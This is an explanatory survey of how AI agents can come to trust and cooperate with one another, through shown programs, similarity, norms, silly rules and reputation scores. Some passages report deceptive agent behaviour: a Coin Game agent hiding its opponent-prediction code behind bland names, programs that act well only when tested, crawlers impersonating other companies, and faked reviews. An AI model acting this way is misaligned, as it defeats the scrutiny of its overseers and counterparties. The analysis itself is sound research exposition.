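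The same ratio determines how much more a strategy loses by being misread than by misjudging others. A cooperative strategy loses 3.43 if a dictator wrongly concludes that it is hostile, but only 0.68 if it shares with someone it was meant to take from. Its author should therefore worry more about writing clearly than about judging others perfectly. This is also true in the payment table, but the difference is smaller because the ratio is 2: the other side's cooperation adds 2 to one's payoff, and one's own cooperation subtracts 1.

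Misreadings were uncommon in this small test. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78. The disagreements were over subtle cases, such as whether Intelligence counts as reciprocal.

Two well-intended strategies can also read each other correctly and still fail to cooperate. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards exploiters. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. When Cooperation coalition and Chivalry meet, each takes from the other.

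This is a small preprint by a single author, and its rankings depend on the nine strategies he chose. Mirror beat Cooperation coalition by only 0.05, so one different decision could have reversed their order. Selfish would do better if more of the other strategies shared unconditionally. If every unit of money were worth the same, sharing would cost the giver as much as the recipient gained, and the advantage of cooperation would disappear. The document describing a strategy also could not misstate its conduct, because the judging model carried out whatever the document said.

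### Similar agents and copies

An agent may not need to read the other's whole rule if it knows how closely that rule resembles its own. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues study policies that receive a single number measuring the difference between them and can cooperate when it is small enough. This approach is more forgiving than CliqueBot, because renaming a variable need not end the cooperation. It still deters cheating if switching to defection raises the number enough for the other side to notice.

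Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two DeepSeek-V3 agents independently write programs that compared code for similarity using simple text tools, then play 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the agents cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat, so it isn't clear how much the comparison contributed.

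An agent can also have a reason to cooperate with similar agents even if no one can detect a switch. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that the translation agent reasons exactly as it does. The translation agent will probably make the same choice, so the purchasing agent is in effect choosing between 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. More generally, suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 0.5.

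This reasoning is controversial. It belongs to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter. One agent's choice doesn't affect the other's, so defecting gains 1 whatever the other agent does. The dispute has mostly seemed to have little practical relevance because people are rarely close copies of each other, but two agents running the same model might be.

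In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the payment table. They told the models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage, and collected ten answers at each similarity level from 0% to 100%.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it couldn't influence the other's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed the two actions throughout. A purchasing agent that expects another model to cooperate with a copy of itself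 should therefore find out which model it is dealing with.

The models also relied too heavily on the score. They responded in much the same way whether they were told it came from decision problems, personality tests or expert exam questions. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at high scores even when told the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated such a score as meaningless, but sometimes cooperated when it was 100%.

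Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. On the expert exam, their answers differed so much that they almost always defected when given a similarity score based on agreement, and their average payoff was 1.02. After reading each other's answers and explanations, they rated themselves as much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. These pairs benefited, but a cheat could gain the same trust by imitating the other agent's style of reasoning.

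Sharing a model doesn't guarantee that two agents will decide alike. Kundu and colleagues point out that agents are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, compression, agent software and instructions. They also cite research that found cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reason alike, rather than on whether they shared a model. Even if the purchasing agent and the translation agent run on the same model, one may be told to save money and the other to maximise fees.

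### When the rule shown is not the rule that runs

All of these arrangements assume that the program or document an agent shows is the one that controls it. Suppose the translation firm can replace a program that does the work with one that takes the money without doing the work, and the purchasing agent can't see the difference. The purchasing agent's decision can depend only on what it sees, so the firm gains by cheating, as in the ordinary game, and a careful purchasing agent won't pay.

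Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program doesn't help if it can distinguish the test from the actual game, because it can then behave well in the test and badly in the game.

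An agent can also mislead others while showing them its real code. In one of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Coin Game matches, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move exactly. It intended to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished code left out the decoy and the comments but hid the prediction behind bland function names. A reader could still have found the prediction by tracing the code, but might have missed it by relying on the names.

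The best solution is to ensure that the agent runs the rule it displays. A neutral service can run the submitted programs itself, as in Tennenholtz's game, or attestation can show which code is running. Both work better for a short payment program than for a language model. Instructions telling the translation agent to finish every paid job are only one influence on what its model does. Even if the displayed instructions exactly matched the ones in use, that wouldn't show that the model follows them.

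The agents can therefore move part of the decision out of the models. For example, a small program that both sides can read could hold the $200 and release it when a named checker approves the translation. This is close to a contract, and it still needs a checker who knows Korean.

Agents can cooperate even with incomplete information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much eight simple programs could learn about each other. More information generally allowed more cooperation, with narrow exceptions when the programs knew very little. These calculations covered a small set of programs, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

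### Exploitable rules, secrets and circular promises

An opponent that can see a decision rule can try to exploit it. If the purchasing agent's rule says to pay any translator with a certain badge, cheats will get the badge. Conditions on how the other program will act are harder to game than conditions on how it looks, but their wording still matters. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, while DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. When they meet, DupocBot defects and the friendlier-sounding CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets 0.

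Duclaux and colleagues settled this case with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The practical lesson is to defect by default and cooperate only on positive evidence, although this turns away some honest agents that can't provide it.

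Disclosure can also reveal too much. The purchasing agent's full rule might contain its price limit, client names or methods that took years to develop. An agent can keep most of this private by disclosing only the part that matters for cooperation, such as "I release payment if the checker approves the work". A trusted third party could also read both rules in full and report only whether each agent would cooperate with the other.

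Partial disclosure works in principle because, to cooperate, each side only needs to know how the other's program will act in this deal, not how it makes its other decisions. But the hidden part of the program must not be able to override the disclosed part. If it contains an instruction to ignore the disclosed rule when the fee exceeds $150, the other side can't rely on the disclosure. The third party has to check for such overrides, and both sides have to trust it with their secrets.

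If two agents each promise "I will cooperate if you will", they both keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. So when Glass's Mirror strategy meets itself, reasoning about what each copy would do can't determine the outcome. The judging model chose sharing, apparently because it treated reciprocal strategies as basically cooperative. Another judge could have chosen the opposite without contradicting either promise.

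Whether two copies of a formal program cooperate depends on the program's design. Two DupocBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, and two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate because each has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. A careless design can lead to mutual defection. Two CupodBots both defect, even though each cooperates by default, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of defection.

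Agents that write their rules in prose should therefore say what happens when each is waiting for the other. The purchasing agent could write, "I will pay if you will do the work, and if our rules allow either result, I choose to pay." The translation agent needs a matching clause. Glass's Universalizability strategy avoids the circularity differently, by checking whether copies of the recipient would share with each other. This works only if the recipient's own rule gives a clear answer, so two Mirrors would still need a tie-breaker.

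## Signalling which norms an agent follows

A tie-breaking clause helps only if both agents have written one. Two agents that have never met don't need the clause in a market where every agent already follows the same tie-breaking rule. A norm is a shared rule about what agents may, must or must not do, which others uphold by reacting when someone breaks it. If the purchasing agent knew that the translation agent followed the norm "deliver what the customer paid for", it could predict what the translation agent would do in many situations without reading its code.

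A message such as "I follow the market's rules" is too vague. The purchasing agent needs to know which rule the translation agent follows, in which situations, towards whom, and how it responds when others break it. An agent may deliver every job for members of its own marketplace but take everyone else's fees without delivering. Another may always deliver but still subcontract to known cheats, which does nothing to keep them out of the market. Researchers call rules about how to respond to violations metanorms, and according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, these vary substantially between human societies.

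Declaring a norm, obeying it and enforcing it are separate acts. A translation firm could publish a confidentiality rule, send its clients' contracts to an outside proofreader anyway, and refuse to work with other firms that share contracts this way. A declaration alone doesn't bind the agent that makes it, but it can make enforcement work better. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages about the norm, and the two together in a game where people could contribute to a common pool. It found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message.

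### Norms written for software

Researchers have written norms for software agents since the 1990s, mostly as obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014), in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish conventions, which everyone wants to follow as long as others do, from "essential" norms, which restrain agents whose interests conflict with the group's. Two agents need only a convention to settle on a file format. Delivery after payment needs an essential norm, and usually a sanction to back it up. A translation market might have these three norms:

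| Type | What the translation agent must, must not or may do | When it applies | If the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Deliver the translation within 14 hours | Once the customer has paid | It refunds the fee |
| Prohibition | Show the contract to anyone else | Once it has accepted the job | It loses its deposit |
| Permission | Consult a proofreader on the customer's list | Once it has accepted the job | (Nothing to break) |

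Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, designed a language that keeps the norm and the sanction separate, so that the sanction can depend on the circumstances. In that language, the obligation looks roughly like this:

```
norm n1: paid(J) -> obligation(translator, not cancelled(J), delivered(J), '14 hours')
         if unfulfilled: s1(J) .
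sanction-rule s1(J): not outage(translator) -> sanction(translator, refund(J)) .
norm n2: sanction(translator, refund(J)) -> obligation(marketplace, true, refunded(J), '1 hour') .
```

Under n1, payment for job J creates an obligation that specifies who owes it, a condition that must stay true, the result owed and the time limit. If the customer cancels, the obligation lapses. If 14 hours pass without a delivery, rule s1 requires a refund unless the translator had an outage, and n2 makes the marketplace responsible for paying it. Unlike commitments that agents create by exchanging messages, n1 applies to every translator in the market, including those that never promised anything. The marketplace may also need an incentive to pay the refund. In Yan and colleagues' own example, an agent responsible for collecting a fine is removed from the system if it fails to do so within 2 seconds.

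A sanction leaves the agent free to break the norm and suffer the consequences. The alternative, "regimentation", makes the violation impossible. For example, a marketplace can regiment the norm against keeping the fee for poor work by holding the $200 until a checker approves the work. Both methods need someone to establish what happened, though *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) assumes a perfect monitor for each norm.

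### What pointless rules can reveal

Nothing in n2 shows whether the marketplace really pays refunds. The purchasing agent could find out by being cheated, but it might lose $200 and miss its deadline. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that "silly rules" give members of a group a less risky way to learn about enforcement. A silly rule, such as a dress code, may matter deeply to the group, but breaking it doesn't directly affect someone else the way breaking an important rule, such as a speed limit, does. For example, the men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, use dark feathers on their arrows and mock the one man who uses bright ones.

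In the model, some members of a group are punishers. In each interaction, an outsider who may break a rule meets two members, a potential victim and a bystander. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers give up a small amount *c* in every interaction to show that they are punishers. Any member can leave the group and get 0 from then on.

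Members don't know the share of punishers, so they estimate it by counting. After seeing α punishers and β non-punishers, a member expects the next bystander to punish with probability α/(α + β). A member with long experience might start with counts of 30 and 20, which give 0.6, and one more non-punisher lowers this only to 30/51, or 0.59. If something has made the member less confident in its estimate, it might start with 1.2 and 0.8, which also give 0.6. A single non-punisher then lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and the member may leave a group that was worth staying in.

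Silly rules let members observe more bystanders, because in the model they add interactions without replacing important ones. If nine in ten interactions fall under silly rules, a member has seen 100 bystanders by its tenth important interaction. If the true share is 60%, the member's estimate is then typically off by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 if it had seen only ten bystanders.

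If *c* is zero, more silly rules are always better. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions before deciding whether to stay, where *d* is the share of interactions that fall under silly rules. When *d* is 0.9999, the member watches 100 interactions, of which only 0.01 on average are important. It therefore learns a lot about enforcement at almost no risk.

Silly rules can ruin a group when members lose a lot by showing their type. If 60% of members are punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average under an important rule. A member is the victim half the time, so it gains 0.1 per important interaction. A punisher loses *c* each time it shows its type, which happens ten times for each important interaction when *d* is 0.9. If *c* is 0.02, it loses 0.2 to gain 0.1. In simulations of groups of 100 with well-informed members, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly at this value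 of *c*, while those with the fewest kept their size.

The results changed when *c* was low and members started with the shaken beliefs of 1.2 and 0.8. About 75% of the groups with many silly rules (*d* at 0.9) still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that survived lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up after a few time steps, while groups with fewer took much longer.

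The argument depends on punishers enforcing both the trivial rules and the important ones. A marketplace could have software reject every message that lacks a job number, which costs nothing, and still never refund anyone. The purchasing agent learns more from a trivial rule that is enforced in a similar way to the important one. If the marketplace promptly refunds 50 cents whenever a translator misnames a file, it has at least shown that it pays refunds.

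### Learning to punish

Silly rules may also help agents learn how to enforce rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using neural networks that learned by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a small simulated world and collected berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate one, every further berry gave that agent only 1 point. The delay made it hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

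Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the others, and whoever hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third kept this taboo and added an identical one on a harmless berry.

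The agents avoided the poison better when it was taboo, and adding a second, pointless taboo raised the group's total reward further. The explanation differs from the 2018 model's. Spotting and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Once they punish reliably, everyone learns more easily which berries to avoid.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives more detail on the timing. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups with only the important rule in the third and fourth of ten training periods (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003). Their lead in total reward did not last, although they continued to do better at avoiding the poison.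 Some groups with only the important rule also relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while groups with the silly rule did not. Punishing an innocent agent loses the group 55 points, compared with 20 for a deserved punishment.

The researchers supplied the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them. A customer who warns others about a dishonest translator usually gets nothing for it. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce rules when they are rewarded for it, but does not explain why they would enforce them without a reward.

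### Can language models pick up a group's norms?

An agent that joins a new marketplace may have to work out its unwritten rules, and agents designed for this can do so by watching others. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents quickly inferred norms from the behaviour of experienced agents and sustained those norms without punishment as the population changed. However, the designers had built the agents to comply with whatever norms they inferred.

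Language models have done worse. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, to a group of two agents based on GPT-5-nano. The group discussed difficult exam questions while following a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." and it lost the benefit of their reasoning. The researchers invented 48 such norms so that the newcomer could not already know them from training.

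A newcomer given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, with accuracy below 30%. It did much better with an added module that used a language model to edit its answers to fit the group's norm. But these modules also copied individual members' habits, which nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module's version of the norm required that symbol, a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

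Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave group members habits such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying a habit left less room for the answer. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

This weakness matters less where a marketplace publishes its rules, because the newcomer can read them. The weakness also limits what the purchasing agent can conclude from a translation agent's good manners, since the translation agent may have copied all the market's customary phrases without learning which rules the market enforces.

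### Marks that identify cooperators

Copying is also a problem for any mark that cooperators use to find each other. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, called such a mark a secret handshake and showed how it can start cooperation in a population of cheats. With the payoffs in the payment table, cheats who meet each other get 1 each. Suppose a share *x* of the population exchange a meaningless signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it and cheat everyone else. They get 2 from each other and 1 from the rest, or 1 + *x* on average, while the cheats still get 1, so the signallers' numbers grow.

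The handshake then attracts impostors, who give it and cheat anyway. While impostors are rare, they get 3 from honest handshakers and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 2*x*, which is always more than the 1 + *x* that honest handshakers get. Impostors therefore multiply until the handshake no longer predicts cooperation and everyone gets 1 again.

*Evolution of Cooperation without Reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulated marks that vary by degree. Each agent had a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. It helped another agent if the difference between their tags was no larger than its tolerance. Helping lowered the helper's score by 0.1 and raised the other agent's by 1, and agents with higher scores left more offspring. Agents helped in roughly three-quarters of their encounters, though none remembered past partners. Cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. A cluster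 of agents with similar tags grew and became more tolerant, then less tolerant agents exploited it, and a new cluster formed after it collapsed.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does Similarity Breed Cooperation?*, objected that the simulation ruled out complete cheats. Tolerance couldn't fall below zero, so every agent had to help others with exactly its own tag. When Roberts and Sherratt let agents refuse this help, cooperation broke down. The objection is decisive for the translation market, where nothing forces an agent to help others that carry its badge.

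Like Spence's signals, a mark stays informative only if agents can't gain by faking it. An impostor gains 1 by cheating an honest partner, so a badge backed by the 2.5 deposit meets this condition if the third party catches more than 40% of cheats. A badge that is only an image on an agent card does not, and trust marks on the web have the same weakness. Even a free mark can stay informative in a pure coordination problem, such as choosing a file format, because agents have nothing to gain by faking it.

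### Conventions that form without a designer

Groups of language models can settle on conventions by themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), a preprint of a 2025 *Science Advances* article, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five interactions, and their instructions didn't mention a wider group.

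In every population, one letter took over. This happened by about the fifteenth round with three of the four models, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning letter was not always random, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose almost equally between Q and M at first. But it went back to M 85% of the time after failing to match with M and then with Q, and went back to Q only 45% of the time after failing with Q and then with M. Asymmetries like this pushed whole populations towards M, and testing a single agent's first choice would not have revealed them.

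Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, a minority of about 25% has been able to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the required share ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat. It also depended on the letter. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents.

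These models are old, each population used only one model, and no agent had anything to gain from a particular letter. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a real market, where some agents would profit from a change. But they do suggest that the purchasing agent should not assume a convention is stable because everyone follows it today, since an operator with a few copies of its agent might be able to change it.

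### Published specifications and robots.txt

Some AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. If the translation agent runs on one of these models, the purchasing agent could treat the document as a declaration of its norms. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution states that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate, but that judgment "can adapt to novel situations". An agent that relies more on judgment may well behave better, but a stranger has less basis for predicting what it will do in a particular case.

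Such a document is a weak promise to other parties. It states how the developer wants the model to behave, but the model may not always comply, and the translation firm adds its own instructions. The purchasing agent may also be unable to verify which model is running. The document does not entitle the customer to a refund if the translation agent keeps the fee. It is most useful where it contains a definite rule that outsiders can test, because the developer's reputation could suffer if its models break the rule.

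The web has a much older norm signal in robots.txt, a machine-readable file that states which automated programs may visit which pages of a website. The file carries no penalty for programs that ignore it. *terms.txt* (2026) calls it a preference signal used as a licensing system, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) points out that it relies on good faith. Websites still use it, and in collections of training data, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text from the most actively maintained sites in April 2023 to more than a quarter of it in April 2024.

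The evidence on compliance is mixed. Earlier research cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules in the files. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some programs falsely identified themselves as other companies' crawlers. Both findings can be true, because a well-known company has more to lose from breaking the rules under its own name than an impostor does.

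*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing the robots.txt file on a real website. One version called for a 30-second wait between pages, another allowed most crawlers to visit only certain pages, and the strictest banned most of them from every page. AI search crawlers' compliance scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, where 1 is full compliance. Even a high score doesn't prove that a crawler read the file, because one that rarely visits would leave 30 seconds between pages anyway. The researchers therefore compared each crawler's behaviour with its behaviour under the site's usual file.

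A website can also use a silly rule to test its visitors. If its robots.txt file bans crawlers from an empty page that no human would visit, any crawler that fetches the page has ignored the file or never read it. Staying away is weaker evidence of good conduct, since a crawler has little to gain from fetching an empty page.

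## Judging an agent by its record and by tests

Well-known companies have more to lose from ignoring robots.txt than impostors do, because website owners remember who broke the rules. A translation agent has a similar reason to do honest work if its future customers can find out how it treated earlier ones.

A company that needs one contract translated may never hire the same agent again, so it can't punish bad work by taking later business elsewhere, but other customers can. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled it with an "image score" that rises when an agent cooperates and falls when it defects.

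### When a record keeps an agent honest

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a record is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, and each agent values the next deal γ times as much as the current one. If everyone can see every past action, agents can sustain cooperation when γ ≥ *c*/*b*. In the payment table, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so γ must be at least 0.5.

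One can also read γ as the chance of another deal. A translation agent that cheats gets 3 instead of 2 now, but later customers no longer cooperate with it, so it gets 1 instead of 2 in each later deal. Its expected loss is γ/(1 − γ), which equals the gain of 1 when γ is 0.5. If customers report a cheat only with probability *d*, the minimum γ rises to 1/(1 + *d*), which is 2/3 when they report half of all cheats.

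An agent that knows which deal is its last has nothing to lose by cheating in it. If everyone expects this, the record gives no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last deal either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first. Even with no known end, everyone may cheat if nobody acts on the record.

The reason an agent defected also matters. Suppose the purchasing agent refuses to pay a notorious cheat in advance. An image score counts this as a defection, so customers who punish cheats damage their own records. "Second-order" rules also consider whom the agent refused, so refusing a cheat doesn't damage its record. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, the "leading eight", that use such information and can maintain cooperation.

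These rules work best when everybody agrees on who has cheated. Suppose one customer wrongly believes that an honest translator kept a fee, and refuses to pay that translator. Customers who know the translator is honest will then think badly of the first customer, and the disagreement spreads. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues in which the leading eight lose stability once agents observe each other privately and with errors. A useful record would therefore include the reason for a refusal, ideally with the messages attached.

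### Reputation among language models

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip among agents built on eight language models. The agents met in pairs, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to help the other, and no pair met twice. When the game had no fixed end, agents built on six of the models never helped anyone. The researchers then let each recipient send everyone a message about what the donor had done. With these messages, donors helped in 60% of cases when they ran on the least cooperative model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and in all cases when they ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

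When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, as the theory predicts, while some chat models kept helping. The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to the prospect of a long game, but doesn't test their behavior over many rounds.

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. The purchasing agent has no experience of the translation market, so it can't check gossip this way.

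When the researchers replaced the gossip messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention for which number was good. Even with that convention, several models did worse than with full messages.

Gossip made much less difference in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) put 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini, some selfish and some inclined to help the group, through a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game. Agents could form opinions of each other, pass them on, and choose whom to deal with again. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

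| What the agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The two experiments are compatible. Ren and colleagues' agents could meet again, so they learned most of what they needed from their own dealings. Zhu and colleagues' agents never met the same partner twice and had to rely on gossip alone, which is closer to the purchasing agent's position. Ren and colleagues also found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, which leaves only about 10% that could warn a customer who is about to pay a cheat.

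### Turning reports into a score

To compare a record with the threshold of 0.75 in the urgent deal, the purchasing agent needs a number. A common choice is the beta reputation score:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

The formula effectively starts every agent with one good report and one bad one, so an unknown agent scores 0.5. A translation agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. At that score, the purchasing agent does no better by paying for the translation than by declining. If the translation agent's operator invents 30 more good reports, the score rises to 39/42, or about 0.93, and the purchasing agent pays.

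Even genuine reports can mislead, because the formula gives every job the same weight. A cheat could translate 20 menus for $5 each, reach a score of 21/22, or about 0.95, and then take the fee for a $2,000 contract without doing the work. The purchasing agent should look for reports on jobs similar in kind and size to its own.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn makes two changes to the beta score. Reports lose half their weight every three days, and the displayed score moves towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. With *n* reports left after this decay, and a beta score of μ, Cairn displays

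*c*μ + (1 − *c*) × 0.5, where *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3).

The agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones would therefore start at 0.69 instead of 0.75, and would drop to 0.63 after three days without new reports. A single very bad report about an unknown agent lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.46, which limits the damage one malicious customer can do. But a three-day half-life works less well for a specialist translator with one job a week than for an online service that thousands of agents use every hour, because the translator would always look nearly unknown.

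In simulations, Cairn coped with false reports while honest raters were in the majority. Once there were almost as many slanderers as honest raters, nearly all the honest agents looked bad. Agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad were caught in 95% of cases within the simulated period, though only after they had let some customers down.

When agents protected themselves by using only partners with good scores, the system almost stopped identifying liars. Nobody hired the suspects, so nobody produced the reports that would have confirmed the suspicion. On a measure where 1 means perfect detection, the result fell from 1.00 with random partners to 0.07.

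Searching Cairn's records has a similar weakness. Chard and colleagues used descriptions of past tasks as queries and checked whether the right tool or data source appeared in the first five results. It appeared for 34% of queries when most reports about it were negative, and for 72% of the other queries. The purchasing agent therefore shouldn't be reassured when a search finds nothing.

### Invented reviewers and fresh names

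The 30 invented reports work because the beta score gives every reviewer the same weight. EigenTrust, which Stanford researchers designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, weights each rating by the rater's own standing. Every agent divides one unit of trust among the agents it has rated well. The standing of agent *j* is then

*t<sub>j</sub>* = (1 − *a*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t<sub>i</sub>* *c<sub>ij</sub>* + *a* *p<sub>j</sub>*.

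Here *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of its trust that agent *i* gives to *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is positive only for a few agents that the network's operators chose in advance as trustworthy. A computer repeats the calculation until the standings barely change, and the constant *a* sets how much of the total standing goes back to the chosen agents in each round.

Thirty fake accounts that praise only each other get a standing of zero if no outsider trusts them. If *a*, the share of standing reserved for agents chosen in advance, is 0.1 and honest agents mistakenly give 2% of their trust to the fake group, the group's total standing *s* satisfies *s* = 0.9 × (*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*)), which gives about 0.15. This is much more than 2% because the fake accounts give no trust to outsiders. Adding more fake accounts doesn't increase the total. Raising *a* to 0.5 cuts it to about 2%, but makes everyone's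 standing depend heavily on the agents chosen in advance.

*AgentValve* (2026) applies a related limit to payments. Agents set capacities that limit how far they trust others. However much fake accounts trust each other, they can't increase the total capacity that honest agents extend to their part of the network.

A cheat can also escape a bad record by changing its name. An agent with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones has a beta score of 0.25, and registering again raises it to 0.5. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001. Where new names are free, a market has to treat newcomers with some distrust, or cheats will keep registering again. Honest newcomers therefore get worse terms until they have a record.

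An entry fee can help here because an honest agent pays it once, while a cheat pays it again for each new name. A flat fee couldn't separate the two in a single deal. In the payment table, cheating brings an extra 1 each time, so a fee slightly above 1 makes cheating unprofitable if agents expect many more deals. This works only if cheating reliably ruins the old name.

### What an open registry contains

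ERC-8004, a standard published by Ethereum, lets almost anyone write to an agent's record. It describes three registries on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes it. The reputation registry stores customers' feedback, and the validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

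The standard warns that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation, and it leaves other services to filter them out. One published version limits scores to between 0 and 100 and requires the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The contract now in use does neither, though it does block ratings from the accounts of an agent's owner and authorised operators. They can get around this by using a new account.

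Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation event on three blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
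| Valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
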